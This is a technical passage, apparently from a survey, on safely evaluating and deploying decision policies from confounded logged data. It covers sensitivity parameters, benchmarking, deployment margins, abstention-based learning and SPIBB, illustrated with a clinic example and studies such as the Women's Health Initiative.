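The method avoids exponential growth by assuming that w(s) is the same for every value of the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou give two cases where this holds: a factor fixed for each individual, such as socio-economic status, and one that changes randomly at every step. The assumption excludes hidden factors that earlier actions influence. If the clinic's drug made patients frailer, and clinicians noticed the frailty without recording it, the bounds could be wrong.

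The search is also hard to carry out, because an exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. For larger problems, Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search, which gives a lower bound that is too high if it misses the true minimum. They tested their method on small problems, where checking is easier. In a random walk between two states, the bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value of 1.5 for every version of the process they tried. They prove that the estimated bounds converge to the correct ones as data accumulate, but they do not provide a confidence limit for a finite sample. An organisation would need both an exact solution and an allowance for sampling error before relying on the lower bound.

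### Proxies for the hidden state

Sequential logs often contain proxies for a hidden confounder, because the confounder affects variables recorded before and after each decision. These proxies can make it possible to identify a policy's value exactly despite the confounding.

Suppose a nurse scores 80% of frail patients and 30% of robust patients as high-risk. If 55% of all patients have a high score, half of all patients must be frail, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the two rates were 52% and 48%, a high-score share of 50% would also imply that half are frail, but an error of one percentage point in that share would change the estimated proportion of frail patients by 25 points. If the rates were equal, the score would provide no information about frailty. In practice, the analyst does not know these rates and has to infer them from how several proxies are related.

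*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Tennenholtz and colleagues that uses previous and future states in this way. The method requires certain probability matrices to be invertible, which in effect means that every hidden confounder has an observed proxy. An analyst can check whether the recorded proxies vary, but cannot confirm from the logs that no other confounder exists.

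Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, use proxies for a different gap in the records, namely errors in the logged action. A hospital chart may show that a patient received a drug when the nurse never gave it. Their method treats the patient's next state as a second signal of what really happened. It identifies the candidate's value under four conditions:

- The logs cover the situations and true actions that the candidate would produce.
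- The true action affects the reward, the recorded action and the next state.
- Given the current state and the true action, those three variables are independent of each other.
- The recorded action is more informative than a random guess.

The method also yields confidence intervals in large samples, so its results can support a deployment decision when the conditions hold. It corrects errors in the treatment record, but Bian and colleagues assume that the true action depended only on the recorded state. An unrecorded illness that influenced both the treatment and the outcome would violate this assumption, and the method would not correct for it. Such an illness could also make the reward and the next state depend on each other.

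### Better policies without a usable bound

Recent work on confounded reinforcement learning often aims to produce a policy that performs well rather than to guarantee its value before deployment. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) modifies the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action. When the logged action differs from the one being evaluated, the modified version assumes the lowest possible immediate reward followed by the worst possible next state. This extends Manski's bounds to sequences and needs no limit on Γ, but it requires the hidden factors to be drawn afresh at each step.

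The new method was tested on 12 Atari video games. An expert program with a full view of the screen produced the data, while the learner saw the screen with some areas masked. In Pong, for instance, the learner could not see the opponent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 across the games and beat the expert in seven of them. Standard versions of the algorithm that used the same data averaged about 0.1.

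Li and colleagues obtained these scores by letting the policies play, which an organisation cannot do before deployment. In theory the method also provides a lower bound on the best achievable value, but the experiments approximate it with a neural network and search for the worst next state by random sampling. Even an exact bound could not justify replacing the behaviour policy because, like Manski's, it can never exceed that policy's value. It could at most show that the learned policy meets a lower standard, such as a fixed safety threshold.

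The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method that adjusts for proxies and reports 65% higher reward under confounding. The 65% figure measures performance in test environments and does not provide a lower bound for a new problem.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) computes an upper bound on the best achievable value from confounded logs of simulated robots. It uses the bound to give a new learner extra rewards for moving towards promising states, which speeds up training without changing which policy is best. The learner still has to practise in the environment, and an upper bound cannot show that a candidate policy is good enough to deploy.

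## Choosing the allowance for confounding and the margin

Before an organisation can act on a lower limit for the gain, it must choose two numbers that it cannot get from the logs. One is Γ, the allowance for hidden confounding. The other is the *deployment margin*, m, the smallest guaranteed gain for which the organisation would replace the baseline.

### The decision rule

The analyst calculates the lowest and highest gains possible at the chosen Γ, then widens the range for sampling error with a one-sided 95% confidence limit at each end. The organisation then follows one of three courses:

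- Deploy the candidate if the lower limit of the gain is at least m.
- Reject the candidate if the upper limit is below zero.
- Otherwise, abstain.

Rejection and abstention both leave the baseline in force, but only rejection settles whether to switch policies. The organisation also abstains if the upper limit is positive but below m, though it can note that any improvement is too small to justify switching.

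Steier gives similar advice for confounded data. He writes that deployment may be warranted if the interval for the candidate's value is "narrow enough to support a confident decision", for example because its lower end exceeds the behaviour policy's value "by a meaningful margin". If the interval is wide, he recommends abstaining and collecting data that can resolve the confounding. But the right test is whether the lower end exceeds the behaviour policy's value by that margin, however wide the interval is.

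Suppose that only 20% of the clinic's untreated patients had recovered, instead of 50%, with the logs otherwise unchanged. At Γ = 2, the gain of "treat everyone" would be between +0.06 and +0.36, which supports deployment at any margin up to 0.06, before accounting for sampling error. In the original clinic, the gain is between −0.12 and +0.18. That interval is also 0.30 wide, but it does not support deployment at all.

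Suppose a candidate would treat 100 more of the original clinic's patients, picked at random from the 6,000 left untreated. Even with no limit on Γ, its gain is between −0.005 and +0.005. The interval is narrow because the candidate changes so little, and it does not show whether the change helps. An organisation that preferred candidates with narrower intervals would favour those that differ least from current practice.

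### Comparing hidden factors with recorded ones

If Γ is too low, the lower limit loses its guarantee. In simulations from *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025), nominal 95% confidence intervals could contain the true effect far less often when the assumed limit was below the real strength of confounding. The shortfall grew with the hidden factor's effect on the outcome. If Γ is too high, the organisation abstains whatever the logs contain. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes choosing plausible strengths of confounding as the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis.

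Analysts usually start with *benchmarking*, which means treating a recorded feature as if it were missing and measuring how much the propensities change. Suppose half of the clinic's patients live alone. The clinicians treated 36% of them and 44% of the others. Among treated patients, the recovery rate was the same in both groups, and this was also true among untreated patients. If the analyst leaves out this feature, every patient has a propensity of 40%, or odds of 0.667. Including it changes the odds to 0.563 for patients who live alone and 0.786 for the rest. The larger change is a factor of 1.19, so a hidden factor that moved the odds as much as living alone would correspond to a Γ of 1.19.

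Jin and colleagues did this for Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. They had records of 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended another preschool and 1,051 attended none. For each feature, they estimated the propensities with and without it and calculated the change in every child's odds. They took the 95th percentile of these changes, then the largest value across the three options. They set Γ to 3.6, the figure for family income, which was the highest. The mother's score on an aptitude test was next at 2.55, and most of the others were between 1.5 and 1.9.

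The 95th percentile leaves out the one child in twenty who had a larger change for the feature and option in question, whereas the marginal sensitivity model requires Γ to hold for everybody. The maximum would follow the definition more closely, but a single unusual child could determine it. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that critics call worst-case models too pessimistic for this reason, and proposes limiting the average departure from the estimated propensities instead. An analyst who prefers an average has to use it in both the bounds and the benchmark.

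The factor's strength and the breakdown value must also be defined by the same measure. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds under two values of a factor, which gives living alone a strength of 0.786 / 0.563, or about 1.40. Comparing 1.40 with a breakdown value from the marginal sensitivity model would overstate the threat.

### Objections to benchmarks

The most serious objection is that the strength of a recorded feature is little guide to the strength of an unrecorded one. In World B, the clinicians' bedside impressions correspond to a Γ of 2, but the benchmark from living alone would still be 1.19. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true strength can differ by any amount from a value calibrated on observational data, and that no theoretical result connects the two, even with infinite samples. *Identification and Semiparametric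 Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) adds that a benchmark bounds the hidden factor only under the strong assumption that hidden and recorded factors are in effect interchangeable. For the marginal sensitivity model, the analyst must assume that omitting the hidden factor would cause the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025).

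Defenders reply that a benchmark is useful when someone knows enough about how people made the decisions to argue that the most important influences were recorded. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, illustrate this with a study of whether civilians injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less favourable to peace. Bombing within a village was crude, and the attackers knew almost nothing about individuals, but the militia singled out women for sexual violence. It is therefore hard to imagine a hidden factor that predicted injury better than gender. The estimated effect on an index of attitudes was 0.097. If a hidden factor were three times as strong as gender, the effect would still be 0.03, but it would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

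The same argument is weaker for Head Start. Jin and colleagues write that administrators had discretion over admissions where places were short, and that families who valued early education may also have helped their children in unrecorded ways. The data cannot show that such factors matter less than income, so 3.6 is a reference point and not an upper bound. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) likewise cautions that benchmarks cannot rule out confounding.

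Using a recorded factor's apparent strength as a benchmark can also mislead even when the hidden factor is exactly as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, simulate a treatment that has no effect, with one recorded and one hidden factor that influence treatment and outcome equally. The standard estimate of the effect is 0.5. Adjusting it for a hidden factor with the recorded factor's apparent strength reduces it only to 0.31, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that a similar hidden factor could not explain the result.

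Using a recorded factor to estimate Γ for an equally influential hidden factor can give too low a value, partly because the hidden factor is still missing when the analyst measures the recorded one. Suppose two symptoms each affect half of all patients, independently of each other. Clinicians treat 20% of patients with neither symptom, 50% of those with one and 80% of those with both, but the logs record only the first symptom. Leaving out the first symptom changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.86, but the correct Γ for the second is 2.15, even though both symptoms have the same influence. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reports a similar understatement for its own sensitivity parameters.

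For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett propose a formal bound that corrects for the missing factor. In their simulation, it brings the estimate down to zero, the correct value. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* develops formal comparisons for studies of change over time, with separate comparisons for the hidden factor's influence on treatment and on outcomes.

In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) assume that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of the measured confounding. The confidence interval then accounts for the sampling error in this benchmark, which can make a conclusion look either more or less robust. They also warn that leaving out one feature at a time may miss the joint effect of several similar ones. If a clinic records both age and year of retirement, omitting either alone will barely change the propensities,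 so the analyst should omit them together.

### Expert judgement, instruments and past trials

Clinicians may find treatment probabilities easier to judge than a value of Γ. In the clinic, Γ = 1.1 means that every patient's chance of treatment was between about 38% and 42%, whatever the clinician noticed at the bedside. At Γ = 1.2 the range is 36% to 44%. An analyst can describe pairs of patients with identical records and ask clinicians what else would have influenced the choice of treatment, and by how much. If they reply that they would almost never give the drug to a visibly frail patient, a Γ near 1 is too low.

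An instrumental variable can provide another reference point for Γ. Jin and colleagues used one in a job training study of 9,223 applicants, in which researchers had randomised eligibility but about 23% did not comply with their assignment. They increased Γ until the lower bound on the benefit of training was no higher than the instrument's lower bound for 80% of applicants. This gave Γ = 2.5 for the method that maximises guaranteed improvement, but that method already recommended training for almost nobody at Γ = 1.5. The figure of 2.5 is also a questionable measure of confounding because it depends on how wide the instrument's bounds are, so poorer compliance could raise it even if applicants' hidden motives were no more influential.

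Past trials provide more direct evidence. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compare a trial with observational data on the same treatment. For each Γ, they calculate the range of average effects compatible with the observational data and test whether the trial's estimate falls within it, allowing for sampling error in both. The smallest Γ that passes this test is a lower confidence bound on the true strength of confounding.

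They applied this to the Women's Health Initiative, treating the time since a woman had started hormones as a hidden factor. Their *critical value* is the Γ at which the observational study could no longer establish the direction of the effect.

| Outcome and women included | Lower bound on Γ from the trial | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease, up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.224 | 1.164 |
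| Coronary heart disease, no earlier use | 1.009 | 1.017 |
| Stroke, up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.207 | 1.172 |
| Stroke, no earlier use | 1.052 | 1.017 |

For heart disease, the trial revealed enough confounding to overturn the observational result when the data included long-term users, but not when they included only women without earlier use. For stroke, the trial revealed enough confounding to overturn the result in both cases.

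A lower bound of this kind can be enough to reject a candidate but not to approve one, because the true Γ may be higher. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that the method misses confounding that cancels out on average, and that confounding among people unlike those in the trial could be arbitrarily strong. The method also assumes that the treatment works equally well in both studies for people with the same recorded features. If it does not, the method may count the difference as confounding. An organisation that borrows a Γ from a trial of another treatment must also assume that its staff chose the two treatments in similar ways.

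### Reporting the breakdown value

Since none of these methods determines Γ, an analyst should report the breakdown value as well as the decision at one chosen Γ. Readers who disagree about the likely strength of confounding can then judge for themselves. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) and *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) note that breakdown values apply to more than one kind of conclusion, so an analyst can also report one for the claim that the gain is at least m.

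*A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) stresses that a breakdown value is hypothetical. The value does not estimate how much confounding the data contain, so a value of 1.5 may be reassuring if staff followed a written protocol and worrying if they relied on unrecorded conversations.

Cinelli and Hazlett go further and reject both universal thresholds for robustness and the use of sensitivity analysis for automatic judgement. This is a fair objection to a rule that deploys a policy whenever a number exceeds a limit. But the organisation must still decide how to treat its next patient, and keeping the baseline is also a decision. The rule is defensible if people who know how the past decisions were made choose Γ for the case at hand and give reasons that others can challenge.

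### What the margin pays for

The lower limit concerns only the logged outcome, in the population that produced the logs. The margin covers other reasons why a switch might disappoint. Here is how the clinic might arrive at m = 0.02, which is 200 recoveries per 10,000 patients:

| Reason | The clinic's estimate | Recoveries per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harms outside the measured outcome | One in 100 of the 6,000 newly treated patients has a reaction as bad as a lost recovery | 60 |
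| Switching costs | Training, monitoring and extra drug supplies | 40 |
| Drift between logging and deployment | Newly treated patients recover 1.7 percentage points less often than the logs suggest | 100 |
| Model error | The estimates are simple counts, so no allowance | 0 |
| Total | | 200 |

Kallus and Zhou similarly write that a treatment with a risk of toxicity or adverse effects needs strong evidence. If an organisation records such harms, it can include them in the outcome. Jin and colleagues did this with costs in the job training study by subtracting $1,216, the average cost of services, from the earnings of each person who took part. When costs depend on who receives treatment, including them in the outcome is better than using the margin, because a learned policy can then take them into account.

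Drift matters only if it changes the difference between the two policies' values. If next year's patients are sicker but respond to the drug as before, both values fall and the gain is unaffected. Comparing older logs not used in the test may show how quickly the gain tends to change. An allowance for model error is appropriate when the bounds rely on complicated estimates of propensities or outcomes, since confidence limits usually assume that those estimates become accurate with more data.

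The margin should not include sampling error or confounding, because the lower limit already allows for both. At Γ = 1.1, the clinic's lower limit of +0.025 is enough for a margin of 0.02. If somebody added 0.01 to the margin because "the sample is only 10,000", the clinic would abstain after deducting the same sampling error twice. Raising the margin because the data are observational would count confounding twice in the same way. Similarly, an organisation that has subtracted treatment costs from the outcomes should leave them out of m. (The margins that appear in learning theory, which describe how far treatment effects are from zero across a population, are a different quantity.)

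### The clinic with a margin of 0.02

For Γ up to 1.5, the lowest gain of "treat everyone" is 0.30 − 0.24Γ. Setting this equal to a margin of 0.02, or two percentage points, gives Γ = 0.28 / 0.24, or about 1.17. The margin therefore reduces the breakdown value from 1.25 to 1.17, and allowing for sampling error reduces it further, to about 1.12.

| Margin | Breakdown value before sampling error | Breakdown value with sampling error |
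|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 0.02 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.03 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

With m = 0.02, the clinic should deploy "treat everyone" if it is confident that Γ is at most 1.1, because the lower limit at that value is +0.025. At Γ = 1.2 the lower limit is only +0.001, so the clinic should abstain. It cannot reject the candidate at either value, because the upper limit is well above zero.

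With a breakdown value of 1.12, the clinic can deploy only if it believes that every patient's chance of treatment was between about 37% and 43%. A hidden factor with as much influence as living alone, which had a benchmark of 1.19, would remove the guarantee, and so would one with about two-thirds of that influence on the log-odds scale.

### Fixing Γ and the margin in advance

Anyone who saw these results before choosing Γ and the margin m could get whichever decision they wanted using values that sound reasonable. Γ = 1.1 with m = 0.02 and Γ = 1.2 with m = 0 both lead to deployment, while Γ = 1.1 with m = 0.03 and Γ = 1.2 with m = 0.02 both lead to abstention.

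An analyst who favoured deployment could always pick a Γ just below the breakdown value. The rule would then approve every candidate that passes at Γ = 1, including "treat everyone" in World B, and the allowance for confounding would have no effect. Lowering the margin after seeing the result is just as damaging, because a disappointing result does not reduce the expected reactions or switching costs. McClean and colleagues warn that researchers could also choose benchmark features that make the confounding needed to overturn a result look large. Comparing the breakdown value with several weak features would do this.

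An analyst also should not choose the Γ that gives the best-performing policy in a test. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, the true Γ was about 4.5, but the method that maximises guaranteed improvement achieved the highest average outcome when it assumed a Γ of about 2.7. The lower setting performed better there because it was less cautious, but its lower bounds did not allow for all the confounding.

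Fixing Γ early is practical because benchmarks based on propensities require only the features and the actions. The analyst can calculate them, and interview the staff, before anybody looks at the outcomes. A short written plan is enough. The clinic's might read:

1. *Comparison.* "Treat everyone" against current practice, measured by recovery, using all 10,000 logged patients and the sharp bound from the marginal sensitivity model.
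2. *Error rate.* 5% for each one-sided limit. No correction for search, because a guideline suggested the candidate before the analysis.
3. *Allowance for confounding.* Γ = 1.2. Living alone gives a benchmark of 1.19, and the clinicians know of no stronger unrecorded reason for their choices.
4. *Margin.* m = 0.02, made up of 0.006 for reactions to the drug, 0.004 for switching costs and 0.01 for drift.
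5. *Results to report.* Both limits of the gain at Γ = 1.2, and the breakdown values for a gain of zero and a gain of 0.02.
6. *If the clinic abstains.* Current practice continues, and a named person proposes within three months how to obtain data that could settle the question.
7. *Changes.* If somebody identifies a stronger hidden factor, the clinic raises Γ and records why. It lowers Γ or m only for a test on new data.

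Under this plan the clinic abstains, because its lower limit of +0.001 is below 0.02.

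## Learning policies that depart from the baseline only where the data support it

An organisation can follow a new policy for some cases and keep the old one for the rest. This sometimes guarantees a gain when a complete switch would not.

In the version of the clinic whose logs record severity, 90% of the treated and 80% of the untreated mild cases recovered, compared with 30% and 20% of the severe ones. At Γ = 1.8, the lowest gain of "treat everyone" is −0.004, so the clinic should abstain from deploying it. Giving the drug to the 3,000 untreated mild patients would add at least 60 recoveries, but giving it to the 3,000 untreated severe patients could reduce recoveries by up to 100. If the clinic treats every mild patient and lets its clinicians decide whom to treat among the severe ones, the lowest gain is +0.006.

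Researchers have proposed several ways to find such partial improvements automatically. They differ in what makes the policy fall back on the baseline, and only some protect against hidden confounding.

### Minimising the worst-case loss against a baseline

Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the highest guaranteed gain over a baseline π₀. For each policy π they estimate the gain as

Σₐ [ Σᵢ wᵢ · (π(a | Xᵢ) − π₀(a | Xᵢ)) · Rᵢ ] / Σᵢ wᵢ,

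where the inner sums cover the logged cases that received action a. They let each weight wᵢ vary within the limits of the marginal sensitivity model, find the weights that make the gain smallest, and choose the policy for which this smallest gain is largest. In their own terms, with outcomes as losses, they minimise the worst-case regret.

The baseline has a gain of zero over itself whatever the weights are. If the search includes the baseline, it can select another policy only if that policy's lowest estimated gain is positive. A case that both policies would treat alike adds nothing to the numerator, so departing from the baseline is useful only if it improves the worst-case gain.

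Finding the worst weights mostly requires sorting, even with thousands of cases. Suppose five treated patients had quality-of-life scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, that the usual weight is 2.5, and that Γ = 2 allows weights between 1.75 and 4. The drug looks worst when scores below some cut-off get a weight of 4 and the rest get 1.75, so only the cut-off has to be found.

| Patients given the largest weight | Weighted average score |
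|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| Lowest one | 5.18 |
| Lowest two | 4.98 |
| Lowest three | 5.13 |
| Lowest four | 5.49 |

The average falls and then rises as the cut-off moves, so a computer can find the minimum quickly. The algorithm alternates between finding this minimum and changing the policy slightly to improve its result under the current worst weights. Kallus and Zhou restart it from 15 random starting points, keep the best policy, and return the baseline if that policy has no positive guaranteed gain.

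This calculation gives the looser of the two bounds described earlier, so the method may miss improvements that a sharp bound would reveal.

### The improvement theorem

Converted to rewards and two actions, Kallus and Zhou's theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true gain is at least its lowest estimated gain minus

(1/ν) · (B·K + 3) · √( 2 ln(20/δ) / n ).

Here B is the largest absolute value an outcome can take, K is a constant that grows with the flexibility of the class of policies, and ν is the smallest probability of either action for any patient, given the hidden factors. The deduction shrinks as the number of cases n grows, even though the confounding remains. If the analyst has to estimate the propensities, errors in those estimates add a further deduction.

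The theorem assumes that the correct weight of every logged case lies within the permitted limits, and no amount of data can confirm this.

The formula, like the guarantee of Hess and colleagues, is too conservative to certify a policy directly. For the clinic at Γ = 1.2, ν is 0.36, and with 10,000 patients and δ = 5%, the deduction is at least 0.29 even if K is zero. The clinic would therefore still need to test the learned policy on separate records.

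The choice of baseline matters more here than in policy learning without confounding, where changing the baseline shifts every policy's estimated gain by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. With confounding, the worst-case weights depend on where a candidate policy differs from the baseline, so a different baseline can produce a different policy. A safe fallback also has to match what would happen without the new policy. If the clinic used "treat nobody" as its baseline and the method fell back on it, 4,000 patients would lose their treatment without any evidence that this was better than current practice.

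### A test on the Women's Health Initiative

The hormone programme described in the first section offered a rare chance to learn a policy from confounded data and check it against a randomised trial. Kallus and Zhou trained on 48,458 records from the programme's observational study and tested on 13,594 from its trial. The baseline was to treat nobody.

Kallus and Zhou built a semi-synthetic outcome by taking each woman's real systolic blood pressure and subtracting an artificial bonus of between 0.5 and 1.5 points if she had received hormones, to represent relief from menopause symptoms. As the bonus grows, treatment goes from bad for nearly everyone to good for nearly everyone, and in between the best choice depends on the woman. They compared their method with two standard ones that ignored hidden confounding and learned similar policies, one from ordinary weights and the other from estimated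 treatment effects.

The table converts some of their results for the robust method into gains over treating nobody, measured in points of blood pressure and estimated from the trial.

| Bonus for treatment | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.13 | Γ = 1.17 | Γ = 1.22 | Γ = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.71 | −0.33 | +0.44 | +0.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.86 | −0.39 | +0.17 | +0.54 | +0.67 | +0.09 |
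| 1.00 | −0.18 | −0.28 | +0.10 | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| 1.21 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.30 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| 1.50 | +0.37 | +0.36 | +0.30 | +0.19 | −0.09 |

With a small bonus, the robust method avoided the harm that the standard methods caused, but it could not improve on treating nobody. With a bonus of 0.93, both standard methods did harm, while the robust method gained 0.47 points at its best setting. With the largest bonuses, even the confounded weighting method was beneficial, and the robust method often did worse than that method because it fell back on treating nobody. With mid-sized bonuses, the robust policies tended to treat younger women, which agrees with later medical advice.

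The results support both the method and caution about Γ. At Γ = 1.05, which allows for almost no confounding, the learned policy did harm at every bonus in the table except the largest. At about 7.4, the highest Γ in the experiment, it gained nothing at any bonus. The useful values of Γ lay in a narrow range that changed with the bonus, and an organisation without a trial would not have known where that range was.

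Chance also affects these figures. If blood pressure varies between women with a standard deviation of about 17 points, the estimated gain from treating everybody has a standard error of about 0.3 in a trial of this size, and several of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

To help analysts choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou propose a *calibration plot*. Analysts train a policy at each of several values of Γ, then calculate how badly each policy could perform if the real confounding were weaker or stronger than assumed in training. In the hormone data, the policy trained at Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the real value was between 1.1 and 1.2. The policy trained at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was milder. Trial results for nearby values were mixed. Policies trained at 1.13 and 1.15 gained about 0.45 points with a bonus of 0.71, but lost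 0.28 and 0.06 points, respectively, with a bonus of 1.00.

The plot shows that learning and certification can use different values of Γ. A policy trained at Γ = 1.14 may pass a test at Γ = 1.2. The deployment rule depends only on the value used in the test.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention*, by Sawarni and colleagues, addresses a different source of doubt, which is that limited data can make several policies look almost equally good. The learner can be fairly confident in an action for a patient if these policies all recommend it, but if they disagree, the data don't show which action is best for that patient.

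The learner follows these steps:

1. Split the logs in half. In the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Keep every other policy whose estimated value is close to the best. The tolerance is tighter for policies that rarely disagree with the best one, because such comparisons contain less noise.
3. Turn each remaining policy into an abstaining one, which follows the best policy where the two agree and abstains where they differ.
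4. Choose among these abstaining policies using the second half of the logs.

Suppose the best rule in the first half treats patients under 60, and a rule that treats patients under 65 does almost as well. The abstaining policy then treats patients under 60, does not treat those 65 and over, and abstains for those aged 60 to 64.

For the last step, the learner scores abstention as the average outcome of choosing between the two actions by coin toss, plus a bonus p. In the clinic without severity data, if nothing relevant is hidden, 60% of patients would recover with the drug and 50% without it, so a coin toss scores 0.55. With p = 0.05, abstaining scores 0.60, the same as treating. In general, the better action beats a coin toss by half the size of the treatment effect, so abstaining scores higher than either action if the effect is smaller than 2p.

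Rewarding abstention makes the bound on *regret* shrink faster as data accumulate. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one in the class. Without further assumptions, the bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logs. Sawarni and colleagues prove that if abstentions earn the bonus p, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(pn), apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 times as many logs, the bound then becomes about 100 times smaller instead of 10 times.

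A rough version of the proof shows why. Let D be the share of patients on whom the good policies disagree. Random error in comparing those policies is at most about c·√(D/n) for some constant c, and abstaining on the disputed patients earns at least about pD/2. The shortfall is therefore at most

c·√(D/n) − pD/2.

The error is small when D is small, because the policies hardly differ, and the bonus offsets it when D is large. The worst case is an intermediate value of D, which gives c²/(2pn).

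The bonus is part of the scoring and does not benefit any patient. If the learner replaces its abstentions with real coin tosses and the score no longer includes p, the bound returns to the ordinary 1/√n. The faster rate also requires a large enough bonus. With 10,000 logs, 1/(pn) is smaller than 1/√n only if p is above 0.01, ignoring constants.

Sawarni and colleagues give the bonus a second interpretation. Suppose average outcomes under either action could have shifted by up to α since the logs were collected. A patient's expected outcome could then change by the full α if the policy always chooses one action, but by only half that if it tosses a coin between the two. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case value is then the same as using a bonus of α/2.

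### Treatment-effect margins

Earlier research obtained the 1/n rate by assuming a *treatment-effect margin*, meaning that for every kind of patient, the drug changes the average outcome by at least some fixed amount h, for better or worse. The two options are then never close in effect, so a moderate amount of data is enough to get nearly all the decisions right.

The assumption is often implausible. If a drug's benefit declines steadily with age and turns into harm at 75, its effect is close to zero for patients near 75, so no positive h is correct. The bonus p works as an artificial margin. It rewards the learner for leaving cases undecided when the effect is near zero, so the proof does not require that such cases be absent.

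If a real margin h exists, abstention also removes the assumption, generally required by earlier results, that the class of policies contains the best possible rule. An analyst who considers only simple decision trees cannot know whether that assumption holds. Sawarni and colleagues run their learner with p = h/2, then use a further third of the data to decide the cases where it abstained. The value h/2 works because, under the margin, the right action beats a coin toss by at least h/2. The method reaches the 1/n rate if any two policies in the class disagree on at most a fixed number of distinct patient profiles, or if the analyst can estimate individual treatment effects accurately enough.

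### Filling the abstentions with the baseline

A clinic must decide how to treat every patient, so the method also has a version for deployment. The analyst runs the learner on training data with several bonuses, from smallest to largest, and replaces every abstention in the resulting policies with the baseline's action. The analyst then uses separate test data to compute a lower confidence limit for each policy's gain, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of bonuses, and returns the first policy whose limit is above zero.

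This resembles high-confidence policy improvement, except that a failed test leads to a candidate that changes fewer decisions. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions and fewer changes to the baseline, which reduces both the potential gain and the noise in estimating it. If a candidate changes decisions for a quarter as many patients, the standard error of its estimated gain is about half as large. A policy that departs from the baseline only where the effects are large can therefore pass a test that a policy with more changes fails.

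The researchers tested this with five bonuses between 0 and 0.20, on synthetic data with between 200 and 5,000 records. They compared it with the two standard versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. All the methods had a target error rate of 5%.

Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the new method approved a worse policy in at most 5% of cases. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did better. With 1,000 or more, the new method found an improvement most often, and its improvements were the largest.

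These conditions were favourable. Each person had five features, and the treatment effect depended on two of them, ranging from −2 to +2 with an average size of 0.67. The standard deviation of the noise was at most 1. The clinic's effect of 0.10 on a yes-or-no outcome is much harder to detect. But about one person in ten had an effect smaller than 0.1 in either direction, so the method worked without a treatment-effect margin.

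In separate simulations, the abstaining policies beat ordinary ones in most settings when p was 0.05. That comparison is less informative for deployment because the score included the bonus for each abstention.

All these guarantees assume that no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. The method assesses how well the data determine the best policy under that assumption, but it does not test the assumption.

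### Following the baseline where observations are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for sequences of decisions in which the recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If an action appears in a state fewer times than a threshold N, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the baseline. The method gives the remaining probability in each state to the well-observed action with the best estimated long-run value.

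Suppose a patient's recorded state allows three doses:

| Dose | Baseline's probability | Times observed | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability with N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 400 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Medium | 30% | 250 | 0.62 | 80% |
| High | 20% | 12 | 0.80 | 20% |

An ordinary learner would always give the high dose, based on 12 observations. SPIBB leaves the high dose at 20% and moves the remaining probability to the medium dose. The estimated values depend on how the policy will act later, so the method recalculates them after each policy change and repeats until nothing changes.

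Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which lets the policy reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not increase it. Under this rule, the policy could drop the high dose if the 12 patients who received it had done badly. The looser rule has no guarantee, but in their experiments it was safer than the original rule and usually performed better.

Many current algorithms use a softer form of the same idea. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common methods, which are to penalise the policy for moving away from actions that the data support and to lower the estimated values of unsupported actions. Both methods reduce the policy's reliance on guesswork, but they do not by themselves guarantee that it will beat the baseline.

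### What SPIBB guarantees

SPIBB's theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than ζ, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain.

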